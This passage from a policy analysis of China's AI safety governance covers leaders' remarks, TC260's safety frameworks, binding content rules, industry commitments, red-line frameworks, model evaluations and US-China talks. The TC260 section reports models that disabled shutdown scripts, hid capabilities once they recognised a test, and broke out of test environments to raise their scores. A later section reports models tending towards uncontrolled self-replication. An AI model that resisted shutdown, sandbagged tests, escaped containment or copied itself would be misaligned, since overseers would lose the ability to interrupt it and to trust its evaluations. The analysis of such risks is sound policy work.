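Schaefer found the renewed support for open source notable because Chinese companies have two growing reasons to abandon it. Frontier models cost so much to train that their makers need to charge for them, and more capable models are more dangerous to release freely. She believes Beijing accepts the risk for now because free models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Neither Xi nor Li explained how anyone would keep control of a model that other people run on their own computers.

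Immediately after his remarks on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in their Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took this as criticism of American curbs on sharing technology. MIRI's memo quotes the remarks on human control but ends the quotation just before this sentence.

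Xi did not explain how to tell an overstretched security claim from a sound one. A government that believed a foreign laboratory was about to lose control of its models might well want to cut off the laboratory's supply of chips, and the laboratory's own government could use Xi's principle to call that an abuse. China may also need the distinction for its own restrictions. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models, though she cannot tell whether the motive would be safety or keeping know-how at home.

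### Li in Wuzhen

On 3 November 2026 Li spoke to about 1,800 people at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026) reports that he wanted technology to extend human abilities and choices "rather than make humans subordinate to technology". He also opposed a "digital iron curtain" and promised to help poorer countries build digital infrastructure.

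Xinhua's report doesn't mention technology getting out of control or severe consequences. This is only weak evidence that Li had dropped the warning, because the subject was the internet and Xinhua's January summary had left out the same warning when Xi gave it. Li's reported remarks are close to his demand at Davos that humans control machines. They also fit the broader idea of control in the essay Arcesati cites, in which people can become subordinate to technology without any system malfunctioning.

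## Which limits became rules or agreements

Chinese regulators have written about losing control of AI in far more detail than the country's leaders have, but mostly in voluntary guidelines. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It does so under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator.

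### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out eight months after Li's remark at Davos. It treated loss of control as a future danger, in which an AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. It also warned that AI could make it much easier for people without expertise to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It did not require models to pass a test for either danger.

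Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as a move from a static list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle. TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also warned that extremists could use models to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction, which would undermine existing controls. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. They noted that the framework was not binding, but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

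The third version appeared on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some hid what they could do once they recognised a test, and others broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable. According to the preface, AI has also begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

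Version 3.0 uses the two terms in Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" as headings. The risks listed under them make the phrase even weaker evidence that he worries about unpredictable AI. Inherent risks include AI deceiving its testers, but also foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. Secondary risks include AI escaping human control, along with effects on jobs and ethics.

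Regulators were still paying attention to biological weapons. Four days before the third version came out, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks from AI as well as loss of control. The central government had already raised chemical risks in a November 2025 arms control white paper. According to AI Safety in China, this was apparently the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals.

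None of this is a prohibition. Version 3.0 calls for holding the "bottom line" (*dixian*) on safety and repeats Xi's July demand that AI always remain under human control, but it also describes AI development as the "first priority" (第一要务). On catastrophic risks, it proposes research into principles that everyone could accept, so TC260 evidently considers the limits unfinished.

Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework "is not mandatory", but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company that ignores it could therefore have trouble later. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped to write the framework, describes three layers of checks in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026): companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But in the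 same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, says that China still lacks routine specialist testing of safety guardrails and for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components.

The regulator may prefer this arrangement. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that yearly updates to the framework let the regulator keep its influence without rushing into new binding laws.

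### What the law forbids

China has strict, binding rules on what AI systems produce. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or spreads pornography, among other things. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the Cyberspace Administration can order it to suspend its service.

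Companies must also pass a safety assessment and file with the regulator before launch, and must label what their systems generate, visibly and in hidden data. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, describes these duties in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The report also lists official campaigns against the abuse of AI and a draft rule on AI companions.

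These laws mainly address illegal content, fraud, disinformation and leaks of personal data. They could apply to a chatbot that gave the public instructions for making a nerve agent, but they do not limit how capable the underlying model may be, and they barely address models that resist their operators. According to AI Safety in China, leading Chinese legal scholars and industry experts explained in *Science* that the rules focus on service providers and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. These exemptions leave a large gap, because China's leading companies open-source many of their best models. The same experts suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

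China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time on 28 October 2025. The new Article 20 promises state support for AI research, data and computing power, as well as better ethical guidelines and stronger monitoring and assessment of risk. It sits in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and AI Safety in China found no new binding obligations for developers in Article 20.

Technical standards could fill in the details, but AI Safety in China reported that the first national standards on AI security concentrated on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on emergencies have the same emphasis. They sort incidents into four levels of severity and set out how companies should prepare, contain the damage and report to regulators. The most serious level includes, for example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national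 security. The guidelines do not mention loss of control, though a company that has practised shutting down a service over a data leak would be better prepared to shut down one that no longer follows instructions.

A proposal by Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would come much closer to Li's red line. He wants a comprehensive AI law, followed by a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, which Li heads, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI under strict criteria. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now. The government first announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer.

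Such a law would also be hard to draft because *shikong* ("loss of control") is a loose term. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control over AI in Chinese writing, so a court might have to decide whether a delivery robot's crash counted as one.

China has been quicker to legislate on exports. It introduced new export controls on AI in autumn 2026, but AI Safety in China wrote that the controls did not mean the end of openly downloadable models.

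### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments that CAICT had drafted through an industry alliance. The commitments cover risk management, the security of models, data and infrastructure, transparency, and research on frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies published examples of what they had done, and CAICT counted 22 signatories in its January 2026 report. The examples let outsiders compare a company's promises with its practice, but the alliance cannot fine anyone or stop a release.

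Under the heading "red lines and bottom lines", CAICT's report also tells companies to determine their own safety goals. It gives the example of Alibaba's compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Elsewhere, the report credits New York State's government with drawing "safety red lines" for the most advanced models. The state's governor signed a law on frontier AI in December 2025.

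The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, has no power to set such lines either, and it does not license models. It is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that represents China in discussions with the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It can help foreign researchers find the right people in Beijing or Shanghai. Its side event at the World AI Conference that July covered the progress and application of AI.

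Companies and officials have moved faster on agents. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in February 2026. Around the same time, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. Several agencies issued warnings, including a Ministry of State Security guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing the program, according to AI Safety in China. The warnings and draft guide were mainly advice on using OpenClaw safely.

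### Yellow lines and red lines

The most specific Chinese red lines are in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its yellow line is an early warning, and its red line marks a risk it defines as intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring.

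Self-replication, one of the areas the laboratory tests, shows how this works. A model that cannot make a working copy of itself would normally be green. If tests showed it could complete important steps towards copying itself without permission, it might cross the yellow line, and the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards and restrict its use. If it crossed the red line, the developer would have to suspend development, deployment or both. A model that could spread copies across outside computers and evade attempts to remove them would be an obvious candidate for red. These thresholds and required responses supply much of the detail missing from Li's remark.

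In the first round of tests in 2025, every model stayed in the green or yellow zone. In another experiment, researchers at the laboratory put 21 models in situations where an agent might copy itself unprompted, such as a sudden rise in demand on a system or a cut in the agent's own resources. AI Safety in China reported that more than half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". A tendency in a staged experiment does not prove that a model could survive outside it, but it does show why it matters where the line is drawn and who draws it.

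For now, the framework binds only developers who adopt it. That could change because TC260 made Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, chair of its new working group on AI safety in March 2026. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year, published in April, included agents, guardrails and data protection, but not thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

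### What the testers found

In November 2025, CAICT published its evaluation of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, rating two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes, according to AI Safety in China. Under the voluntary system, the high-risk rating did not bar the two models' makers from distributing them.

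In February 2026 CAICT released a broader AI Safety Benchmark, which added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results covered only agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The test categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark, and AI Safety in China described the timing of the rest as unclear.

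Concordia AI runs an independent monitor that gives models a risk index based on their dangerous capabilities and the strength of their safeguards. Its first report, in late 2025, found that the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks. The indices of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those of some Chinese model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, rose early and then fell for cyber offence.

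By May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August, according to headlines in AI Safety in China, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a second version of its platform the month before, so new tests may account for some of the increase. No Chinese law requires developers to act on Concordia's scores.

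### A medium-to-low priority

In a November 2025 report, the think tank CAICT explained why loss of control does not come first. It set priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, scored very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. CAICT therefore rated it a "medium-low priority", below chatbot data leaks, which are less severe but far more likely. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

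CAICT's ranking is the best evidence against reading the leaders' speeches as a sign of alarm throughout the Chinese state. CAICT advises the industry ministry and helps write standards, so its priorities have practical effects. The ranking is reasonable if the danger is distant, but a government may need years to build the testing and legal powers to stop a dangerous system, and by then the estimate of likelihood could be out of date. Less than a year later, TC260 collected examples of models evading shutdown and breaking into real systems, which suggest that some precursors of the danger had already appeared.

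Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the group of mainly Chinese experts who wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. The group considers crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing dangers because they already cause harm. But it also wants action on catastrophic risks now. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut the system down.

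Of the 24 countries the group assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report gives its writers' views and does not represent the regulator.

### Agreements abroad

The closest China has come to an AI red line with another country concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use them. This resembles a red line because it rules out a specific act by two governments that could commit it. But it is a political statement with no inspections or penalties, and neither side can easily check the other's command systems. Both also remain free to use AI for early warning and planning, where a false alarm could still influence a human decision.

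Talks on AI more broadly have produced less. US and Chinese officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024, which made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese side. The article also notes that critics suspect Beijing would use such talks mainly to complain about export controls.

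President Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the channel. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) saw value in a shared understanding of bottom lines and in further dialogue, though they did not claim an immediate breakthrough on AI. According to AI Safety in China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. In September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was still proposing an agenda for the talks, including a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

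Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that the two governments could end up with "a channel rather than a process". Officials would have someone to call but would not work together regularly on problems such as how to verify a safety test without exposing a company's secrets. Competition over chips and military uses makes each side suspicious of the other's requests for information. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* adds that China's leaders had not made up their minds about AI safety, even though it had risen on their agenda.

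Trump and Xi met again in September. In mid-October, AI Safety in China was asking what came next for the AI talks, which suggests the summit left much unsettled.

China also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier. The Paris signatories, who include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so China could have signed without accepting a red line.
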